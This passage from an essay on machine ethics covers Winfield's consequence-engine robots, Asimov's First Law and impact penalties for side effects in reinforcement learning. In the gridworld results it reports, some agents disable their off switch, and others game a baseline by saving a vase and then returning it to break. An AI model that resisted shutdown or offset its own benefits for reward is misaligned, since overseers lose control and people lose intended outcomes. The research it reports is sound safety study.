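2. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and to the others.
3. It scores the result for each of them. In the paper's example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into a hole.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine keeps the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it keeps only those with the best result for the human, even if they endanger the robot.
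5. The robot's ordinary controller picks one of the remaining actions, and the process starts again half a second later.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a human who are both approaching a hole:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
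| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

The human's score depends on the robot's action, so the engine discards every action except moving ahead and to the right. The robot bumps into the human to keep her out of the hole.

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a virtual square with 60 cm sides. A second e-puck stood in for the human and could not detect the hole. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, fast enough to test some thirty actions every half second, simulating each one ten seconds ahead. With that many actions, the team replaced the simple scores with a weighted sum, in which moving towards any robot in danger counted for more than moving towards the goal.

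When the ethical robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was in danger, the ethical robot left its route and drove into the other robot's path. This triggered the other robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The intervention worked in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

### Two victims at once

The team then added a third e-puck, so that two "humans" headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*).

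In the 14 failures, the rescuing robot had time to save one of the other two. The videos showed it starting towards one, turning towards the other and reaching neither. The engine scored the two rescues about equally and started afresh every half second with no record of its last choice, so a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. The successes came from small differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes made one appear to be in danger first. Starting afresh had helped when only one robot needed saving, because it corrected the engine's false assumption that the other robot would travel in a straight line.

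The team could have added a rule for breaking ties, but left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose one. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already suggested a solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots that face two equal evils pick one at random and stick to it. A random choice between two identical victims is hard to object to, but the robot must also stick to it, because a robot that chose again at random every half second would still wander between them.

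Even a decisive robot cannot always reach everyone. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid and used a program that checks every possible course of events. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They also proved that if the robot believes someone is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that person never falls in. This guarantee depends on the robot's beliefs, so it does not cover anyone the robot has failed to detect.

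Their version also comes closer to a strict rule. It takes the types of being in order of priority, adds up the harm each action would do to the first type, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for the next type. The robot considers its goal only when choosing among the remaining actions, so no amount of progress toward the goal can outweigh a harm. A maker could put insects on the list after humans. But if every action kills something, the program picks the least harmful one, whereas a strict rule would forbid them all.

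### Asimov's clause about inaction

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot, first, to injure people and, second, to stand by while they come to harm. Winfield and colleagues note that their robot's rule matches this closely, and the second part creates the dilemma. A robot bound only by the first part could have driven to its goal and ignored both of the others. An agent can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by staying still, but it cannot always carry out two rescues. A duty to rescue can therefore be impossible to fulfil even for an agent that has done nothing wrong.

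The second part also requires a different mechanism. A robot that only has to avoid doing harm needs a component that can veto its actions. For a later experiment with Nao humanoid robots, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a software layer that can also force the robot to act.

Asimov considered what would happen without the clause about inaction. In his story *Little Lost Robot* (1947), people at a research station work briefly in mild radiation. Their robots keep rushing in to save them, and the radiation ruins the robots, so the company supplies some robots without that clause. Susan Calvin, its robot psychologist, sees a loophole. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to. Letting go would not injure the man if the robot made the catch, and failing to make it is only inaction, which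 their law no longer forbids. Judging by foreseeable outcomes can close at least part of this loophole, because a robot should consider before letting go whether it will really catch the weight.

Asimov's laws protect only humans. Robert Sheckley's story *Watchbird* (1953) shows what might happen if machines had to prevent the killing of anything. The watchbirds are flying machines that detect when someone is about to commit murder and stun the attacker. They learn from experience and share what they learn, and their definition of murder widens until they stop surgeons from operating, people from slaughtering animals, and eventually all farming. People and animals go hungry, but the watchbirds ignore starvation because they respond only to acts. Their makers build an armed machine, the Hawk, to destroy them. The Hawk also learns, and at the end of the story it discovers there are other living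 things to kill.

The watchbirds' duty is more demanding than a strict no-kill rule, which restricts only the agent's own conduct. A robot following the strict rule steers round the beetle and leaves the thrush alone, but a watchbird would have to stop the thrush, whose chicks would then starve. With better foresight the watchbirds could have predicted the famine, but they still would not have known what to do, because predators cannot all be fed without killing. If they counted starvation as well as killing, as Winfield's scoring would, they would face his robot's dilemma with every predator and its prey.

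### What a prediction leaves out

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this information and fails to deduce that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, instructed to disregard irrelevant effects, sits outside the room listing thousands of them until the bomb goes off.

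Philosophers use the story to explain the frame problem. This was originally the problem of how to describe an action in logic without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Dennett's broader worry is how an agent can pick out the effects that matter without first considering all the ones that don't.

A physical simulator avoids part of the problem. If the bomb is on the simulated wagon, it moves when the wagon moves, without anyone having to ask whether it will. But people still have to decide what goes into the simulation. A writer for Elektor raised a similar doubt, asking Winfield how the method could cope with the endless variety of the human world. He answered that his team had programmed the robot only to choose among alternatives, not for particular situations, and that the simulation did the rest. That fairly describes the design, but in the experiment the team had programmed the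 simulated world in advance, and the robot could not respond to changes in it.

The robot is also limited in how far ahead it can simulate. The laptop could simulate about 300 seconds of events between decisions, which the team divided among thirty actions of ten seconds each. If the robot looked 100 seconds ahead, it could compare only three actions, and it would still miss the ant larvae that die in the sun three hours after it lifts their stone. The main obstacle to predicting those deaths is that the simulator includes neither the sun nor the larvae, so running it for longer would not reveal them. Computing power matters less, because at 600 times real speed the laptop could simulate three hours in 18 seconds, a delay that would be acceptable when the robot doesn't need to act quickly. No one can predict some effects, such as those in the far future.

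A similar failure occurs when the robot can't detect a victim. The ethical robot could locate the others because they wore hats with reflective markers for an overhead tracking system. A beetle has no markers, so the engine would approve a route over it, just as the double-effect program would. The engine can also overlook a harmless action. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the e-puck version tested every action on its grid, while the Nao version tested only a sample, which might not include the only route that kills nothing.

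Even an accurate prediction for each crossing can mislead when there are many robots. Suppose a robot has a one in a million chance of crushing a toad each time it crosses a garden, and it makes ten crossings a day. Its chance of killing a toad in a year is about one in 270, so its owner can reasonably expect it to kill none. A company with 10,000 such robots should expect about 36 dead toads a year. If the crossings are independent, the chance of no deaths at all is less than one in a thousand trillion.

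So each robot can correctly predict that its next crossing will almost certainly harm nothing, while the company can correctly predict that its fleet will kill. A strict rule might permit every crossing and still forbid the company to sell the robots. Some would reject the rule for this reason, because the same argument would count against cars and roads. But a company can reduce the total number of deaths in ways a single robot cannot. If a better bumper halves the risk, it saves about 18 toads a year, though no owner would notice the difference.

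### Whose foresight counts

Don, the boy with the rotten meat, couldn't have foreseen his sister's illness, but his parents could have. Similarly, a robot may be unable to foresee a harm that its designers could. If we count only the robot's foresight, designers can make more deaths excusable by giving it less information. But counting only the designers' foresight would ignore what the robot's sensors pick up long after it has left the factory.

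It makes more sense to judge the robot's decision separately from its designers' decision. The robot chooses a movement using the evidence it has at that moment. The designers chose what to put in its model, and they should answer for what they could have predicted when they made that choice. Winfield's team gave the robot the hole's position. If they had entered the wrong position, the robot might have followed its rule perfectly and still sent the other e-puck into the hole, and the mistake would have been the team's.

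Users may also supply some of the foresight. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a Nao robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The robot uses these figures to decide when to remind the patient and when to alert the overseer. If a figure is wrong, the overseer is the one who failed to foresee the harm.

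This division is harder to apply to robots that run on large language models. Nobody enters their predictions one by one, and the designers cannot list everything the model will treat as dangerous. But the designers can test the model, so what they could have foreseen includes what a reasonable test would have shown.

### How well robot models recognise danger

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues created such a test, ASIMOV, at Google DeepMind and described it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because they were in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Language models can now take rules in English as part of their instructions, and Sermanet and colleagues call a set of these rules a constitution.

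The benchmark has three kinds of question. The picture questions began as ordinary scenes filmed by robots or by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it. Gemini then wrote instructions for the robot, some harmless and some not. The injury questions come from hospital reports. In one, a man is cutting carrots on a mandoline slicer, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The third kind presents ethical dilemmas, including one about a superintelligent AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. In most questions, the model has to say whether an instruction is undesirable, and the score measures how often it agrees with people.

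The evaluation set contains 2,273 actions and instructions, and people labelled 1,140 items. A model with a constitution generated automatically from examples achieved the highest agreement, 84.3%, outperforming models with no constitution or with one written by people. Automatic revision raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Even the best combination disagreed with people on about one question in six. Refusing a harmless instruction also counts as a disagreement, so this figure is not an accident rate. The test is easier than real life in one respect, because it supplies the action and often describes the hazard, whereas a robot in a garden has to anticipate the hazard itself. The results date from March 2025, and newer models may do better.

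A language model is trained on text about a huge range of dangers, but it does not calculate exactly where a wheel will go. A consequence engine calculates this well, but only for things already in its simulation. A designer could combine them by having the language model suggest what to include in the simulation, such as ants under a flat stone, before the engine compares routes.

ASIMOV would not show whether this worked for insects, because its injury questions come from hospital reports of injuries to people. A maker who wanted an insect version would need another source of injury reports, and could start by running the robot over inspected ground and counting the dead insects afterwards.

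## Limiting every effect: planning to avoid side effects nobody listed

A maker who tests a robot by counting dead beetles on inspected ground will miss any harm to the ant larvae under a flat stone, because nobody thought to look there. Some researchers conclude that designers can't rely on a list of forbidden acts, since any list will leave something out. They would rather build agents that do their tasks while changing everything else as little as possible. Such an agent needs a measure of how much it has changed its surroundings, and several plausible measures reward strange behaviour.

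### Conditions a plan may not break

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, made an early attempt to build such caution into a planning program, or planner. They were thinking mainly of softbots, which run errands on a computer. If someone tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, it might do so by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of condition:

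- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
- **restore(C):** if C is true at the start, it must be true again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

In one example, a dont-disturb condition requires every file either to exist or to have a copy on tape. The softbot plans to delete paper.tex, which has no copy. The planner detects the conflict and tries four repairs. It could ignore the conflict if the file were already missing at the start, but paper.tex exists. It could prevent the circumstances that cause the effect, but deletion removes the file in all circumstances. It can satisfy the condition by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise, it must drop the deletion and look for another action.

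A garden robot's planner could apply a strict no-kill rule as the condition dont-disturb(alive(x)), where x stands for any animal. The robot's plan might be to lift a flat stone off the path, roll across and put down its seedlings. Rolling over a patch of gravel kills a beetle only if the beetle is on that patch, so the planner can add a step that carries the beetle aside. A second condition, restore(covered(nest)), makes the robot put the stone back over the ants' nest once it has crossed. If the owner wants the seedlings planted where the stone lay, that goal takes priority over the restore condition and the stone stays off. The dont-disturb condition takes priority over the goal, so if every route kills something, the robot doesn't deliver the seedlings.

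Weld and Etzioni's method works only in very simple settings. They assumed that the agent knows everything about the starting situation, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. The designer no longer has to list forbidden acts, but must list every effect of each act, including what sunlight does to larvae under a lifted stone.

Weld and Etzioni also considered extending the conditions to other people's actions, so that the agent would prevent the harm they might cause and clean up after them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that didn't know everything might also spend all its time checking for dangers instead of doing its work.

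### A price on change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. The designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls. A reward based only on the box gives everything else a value of zero, so the robot may do great damage for a tiny gain.

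Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb surroundings that may reflect what people want. This argument applies less well to beetles, since nobody arranged the path for their benefit, but most effects a wheel can have on a beetle are still harmful.

One of their proposals is an impact penalty, a cost subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to how far it changes the world from a baseline. The baseline is the state of the world against which the designers measure the agent's effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

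*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them, and β sets the penalty for a given amount of change. They prefer a penalty to a prohibition because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, for example, and a suitable β should allow that while still deterring the agent from breaking a vase it could avoid when crossing a room.

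Amodei and colleagues also discuss penalising an agent's influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. They point out that a crude version of this penalty could lead a robot to destroy a vase so that it no longer had the option of breaking it later. A robot penalised for its power over beetles would have a similar reason to kill them.

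### Two beetles and a cart

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a robot has to cross a garden path, and a black beetle is directly in front of its wheel. A few metres along, a green beetle is in the way of a rolling cart, which will crush it unless the robot intervenes. The robot earns 10 points for crossing the path. It loses 1 point for the time it takes to go round the black beetle, and 1 point for the time it takes to push the green beetle clear of the cart. It also loses 5 points for each beetle whose fate, alive or dead, differs from the baseline.

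Designers could choose any of three baselines:

- **The starting state.** This is the world as it was when the robot set off, with both beetles alive.
- **Doing nothing throughout.** This is the world as it would have been if the robot had never moved. The black beetle is alive and the cart has crushed the green one.
- **Doing nothing at this step.** The designers compare each action with a pause at that moment, follow both to their consequences, and charge the robot for the difference straight away.

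The robot's total score for each course of action is then:

| What the robot does | Starting state | Nothing throughout | Nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushes black, leaves green | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Goes round black, leaves green | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Crushes black, saves green | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Goes round black, saves green | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The black beetle survives under every baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot also saves the green beetle, because its death would be a change. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The same penalty would lead the robot to take a snail away from a thrush or stop the gardener picking beans. With either of the other baselines, the robot drives round the black beetle but doesn't save the green one from the cart. A literal no-kill rule permits this too. Whether doing nothing should count as the neutral option is a separate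 philosophical question.

Now suppose the owner likes green beetles and gives the robot 20 points for moving this one out of the cart's way. The robot could then put it back, losing 1 more point for the time that takes.

| What the robot does | Starting state | Nothing throughout | Nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves green and leaves it safe | 28 | 23 | 23 |
| Saves green, then puts it back | 22 | 27 | 17 |

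If the baseline is doing nothing throughout, the robot scores highest by collecting the 20 points and then returning the beetle to the cart. The beetle dies, as it would have done without the robot, leaving no difference to penalise. This is called offsetting. Comparing one step at a time prevents it, because the penalty for the rescue applies once and nothing that happens afterwards cancels it. Putting the beetle back then kills a beetle that would otherwise have lived, so the robot loses another 5 points.

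None of these baselines gives the robot a strict no-kill rule. If going round the black beetle lost the robot 6 points instead of 1, a robot using either of the "nothing" baselines would score 5 for crushing it and 4 for sparing it.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

The beetle example measures change by counting fates, which means somebody has already decided that beetles matter. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no such decision. Theirs starts from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another:

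*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*(*x*; *y*)]

*N* is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y*, E is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. The discount factor γ is 1 or a little less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0.

The obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′). But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every possible state *x*:

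*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of states. A dead beetle puts every state in which it is alive out of reach, so the penalty rises without anyone having mentioned beetles.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in gridworlds, small simulated floors made of squares. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, and averaged them over 20 runs. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent heads for its own goal. An agent using relative reachability took the dish off the belt and scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, but scored close to 1 with either of the other two baselines. In the vase test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was doing nothing throughout and γ was 0.99, the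 agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back to break. The agent did not do this when the baseline was doing nothing at the current step.

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so the penalties caused the failures in those tests. The evidence for using a penalty comes from a third test, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. The agent with no penalty took that route and scored 0, while the agent with a relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one and scored close to 1.

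Relative reachability can also penalize each beetle death less than the one before. Imagine a garden where the only lasting changes are beetle deaths, and set γ to 1. At first the robot can reach every combination of living and dead beetles, since it could crush any of them. The first death puts half of those combinations out of reach, and each later death removes half of what remains. The first death therefore adds 0.5 to the average, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that had already killed nine beetles would have almost no reason to go round the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could fix this, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

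### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what it does to an agent's ability to pursue other goals. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which may be random, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could score on them. They call this attainable utility preservation. If *a* is an action in state *s* and ∅ is doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

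*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could still expect from extra reward function *i* if it took that action and then pursued *i* as well as possible. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the random numbers, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as losing it. Turner and colleagues included gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent can't get reward after it is shut down, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal.

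Five gridworlds tested whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent normally had 30 random reward functions, but five were enough when that number was varied. The full version, which looked nine steps ahead, avoided all five side effects. A version that counted only losses disabled the off switch, and one that compared its effects with the starting state blocked the pallet.

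The look-ahead matters because harm often comes late. If the agent compares only the next moment, a dropped beetle looks fine until it lands.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world of living and dead cells. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and the agent can disturb a pattern merely by approaching it. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its task reward took no account of the green cells, and the researchers measured how far it had altered their pattern compared with a world left to itself. The only extra reward function was a single number that a neural network had learned to compute from the agent's view. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

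| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A single number with no stated connection to green cells protected surprisingly many of them. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so the damage can be detected using almost any of them. Still, even in its best result, the penalised agent caused more than a quarter of the usual damage, which would not satisfy anyone who holds a strict rule. The method also does nothing to prevent mistakes during training, so a robot that learned this way in a real garden would kill beetles while it learned to spare them. When the researchers raised the penalty far enough,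 the agent stopped moving, and a robot that stops can also cause harm.

### The next task

Krakovna's group later offered a simpler reason for caution, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore give the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out tasks that it might receive next:

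bonus(*s*) = β · *D*(*s*) · Σ *F*(*i*) · E[γ^*N*ᵢ(*s*)]

*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Every possible state of the world counts as an equally likely goal.

This bonus alone would lead the robot to save the green beetle, since tomorrow's task might involve it. To prevent this interference, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and replace *N*ᵢ(*s*) with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the cart has crushed the green beetle in the idle agent's world, that agent can never complete a task that needs the beetle alive. The robot then gets no bonus for that task, whether or not it saves the beetle.

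They compared exact calculations with a neural network that estimated the bonus. The figures are average numbers of interferences (for sushi) or side effects per episode:

| Method | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

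Both versions in the table use the idle agent. Without it, the exact method interfered with the sushi every time, and the estimated one did so 0.64 times per episode. The exact method works well but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A garden has many more movable parts.

The baseline that produced offsetting is the idle agent, which does nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues chose it because the step-by-step baseline also has a fault. In their example, an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With enough look-ahead, the step-by-step method penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. An agent that compares its effects with never having opened the door has a reason to close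 it.

Closing the door and returning the green beetle to the cart both bring the world back to what it would have been without the agent. But closing the door prevents a harm the agent was about to cause, while returning the beetle cancels a benefit that somebody wanted. Comparing the world to a baseline can't distinguish the two, because the baseline contains no information about which changes are good. If the designer thought of the green beetle in advance, they could reward the robot for the beetle being alive at the end instead of for moving it, and the robot would then lose its 20 points by putting the beetle back.

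Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty if the agent's effects are measured against that crash.

### Sorting side effects

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify side effects by seven properties. A beetle that dies under a delivery robot might fit as follows:

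| Property | What it describes | The crushed beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Depends on how much beetles matter |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Whether the task can be done without it | Avoidable if there is room to go round |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common after rain |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | Chance, since the beetle may move |
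| Observability | Whether the agent can perceive it | Often unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the task | The seedlings still arrive |

The last row shows why such deaths can go unnoticed. A robot that gets stuck on a stone fails its task, so its makers find out. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify during design. They cite a robot vacuum in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the maker began selling the machine in Asia.

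The methods differ most clearly in how they handle side effects that can't be avoided. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's planner assumes it may not change any feature of the world it is unsure about. If it can't find a plan that leaves all those features alone, it asks a person which ones it may change, and if the side effects are unavoidable, it stops work. Saisubramanian and her co-authors' own method puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance. They say it is unsuitable where safety is critical, and it would be equally unsuitable for a strict no-kill rule.

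Some side effects barely change the physical world but change what people know. Suppose a gardener has put a flat stone beside an ants' nest to remind herself not to step there, and the robot moves the stone two metres to clear its route. The robot can easily move it back, so a reachability penalty would be very small. The gardener then avoids the wrong patch and steps on the nest. Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues call unintended changes to what others know or believe epistemic side effects. They have also worked on planners that preserve other agents' ability to reach their own goals. To apply this work to the stone, the robot would need to model the gardener's beliefs as well as her garden.

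### The beetle that isn't in the description

All these penalties compare descriptions of the world, so they have the same weakness as the double-effect program and the consequence engine. If the description leaves out the black beetle, crushing it adds no penalty. In the example, the robot would score 10 for driving straight over it and 9 for going round. The method was supposed to protect things nobody had listed, but it protects only what a person or sensor has put into the description. Amodei and colleagues noted that the choice of description could determine whether a spinning fan counts as changing constantly or not at all.

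Defenders can reply that a description of the world is much easier to complete than a list of prohibitions. If the description includes the beetle, the designer doesn't have to foresee that the robot might crush it, drown it or shut it in a shed. A learned description, such as the one in SafeLife, can also include things that no designer named. But SafeLife's agent could see the green cells in the grid around it, and a neural network can't learn about a beetle that is indistinguishable from gravel in its camera images.

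An agent can also learn to avoid harm it never perceives. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if a person supplies the feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that lead to the side effect. A gardener who finds crushed beetles on the damp gravel each morning could mark damp gravel as something to avoid, and the robot could then stay off it without detecting a beetle. Some beetles would die before the robot learned this.

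People can also change the surroundings instead of the agent, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. Their robot does its task unaware of its side effects, while a person rearranges things to prevent them. The method depends on that person just as Cakkhupala depended on the monks who should have swept his walk.

### When change is welcome

A second objection is that some side effects are good. A robot watering seedlings may also splash a drought-stricken toad and save it, and a penalty on all change would discourage that splash. Amodei and colleagues agree that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, and say the real aim is to avoid harming others' interests.

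Designers could penalise only losses, which would let the robot rescue the toad without a penalty. But a measure of lost options counts good and bad options alike, so weeding would still count as a loss. Penalising only losses also brings back the off-switch problem. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern as Turner's group: when the baseline was doing nothing throughout, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for every change left it alone. They acknowledge that penalising every change can get in the way of desirable ones. A designer who cares more about being able to stop the robot than about the toad may accept that drawback.

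People can reward the good effects they know they want as part of the task. For the rest, the agent could ask, as Zhang's does, but a gardener might prefer to water the plants herself if she had to approve every side effect. A strict no-kill rule requires less because it concerns only deaths. A robot could combine an absolute bar on killing any animal it detects with a penalty on other changes that is mild enough to allow for the toad.

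### Agents that work on computers

Much of the earlier work used toy worlds, but researchers have since found the same trade-offs in language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on side effects cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it made the agents safer partly by making them less helpful, as the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that reported errors caused further along. Their results suggest that this can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them, as a gardener's report of crushed beetles might help a robot choose a better route.

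*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by testing finished agents. The paper instead looks at training agents on examples of what to avoid. In its tests with ambiguous contacts, no version of the agent learned to ask for clarification. The training apparently did not teach the agents to check when they were unsure, as a robot would need to do when unsure about a patch of gravel.

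Lists are still used too. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives 15 guardrails from coding agents' past failures. Across 300 runs, reviewers counted 129 in which the guardrails improved safety and 32 in which they did some harm, usually by blocking something harmless. That is a good result for a short list, but guardrails drawn from past failures offer less protection against new kinds of failure.

Other work, like Weld and Etzioni's restore condition, deals with cleaning up afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has people compare agents that try to repair damage on a computer, judging them partly by whether the repair causes new harm. Evaluators gave credit to an agent that checked whether its fix had worked. Repair is a realistic aim for software because an agent can often recover a deleted file from a copy and compare the whole disk before and after. A garden robot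 can put back a stone it moved, but it can't revive a beetle it killed, and it has no complete record of what was under the leaves.

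## How much risk of killing a strict rule can allow

An absolute ban on killing is attractive because death is irreversible, but it gives clear guidance only when the robot knows whether a step will kill. If there is one chance in a hundred that an insect lies under the leaves ahead, "never kill" doesn't settle whether the robot may step there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses the ban on killing an innocent person as an example of a principle that is hard to extend from certain outcomes to uncertain ones. If a death had a finite negative value, the robot could multiply that value by the probability of killing, but a strict rule assigns no such value.

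### Any risk, certain killing or a threshold

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply an absolute ban to risky acts. The most cautious is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking the ban. He objects that almost every act has some chance of doing so. If breaking a promise is always wrong, a person who may have forgotten a promise can't safely do anything, because whatever she does might break it. A robot under this version of the no-kill rule couldn't walk on grass, because it might step on an insect. It couldn't stand still either, because an insect might fly into its hot motor housing.

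A defender could save the cautious version by limiting it to intended killing, as the doctrine of double effect does. But Huemer doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions, and the rule would still let a robot crush an ants' nest if its errand were important enough.

At the other extreme, the rule could forbid only acts that are certain to kill. Huemer objects that such a rule would hardly ever apply. A robot lowering its foot onto a beetle in plain view could put the chance of killing it at 99.9%, because the beetle might run away or turn out to be a seed. The rule would then not forbid the step, and the robot could weigh the beetle's life against the time saved.

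The remaining option is a risk threshold, a probability of killing above which the rule forbids an act whatever its benefits. Below the threshold, the rule allows the act if its benefits justify the risk. One complaint is that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be fine when a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. The more serious complaint concerns agents that take several permitted risks.

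### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) gives the standard example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The moral theory in the example permits killing a murderer to save his victims, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. The person with the rifle can't tell whether the skier means to kill them. A strict no-kill rule would forbid the shot in either case, but it faces the same problem with probabilities.

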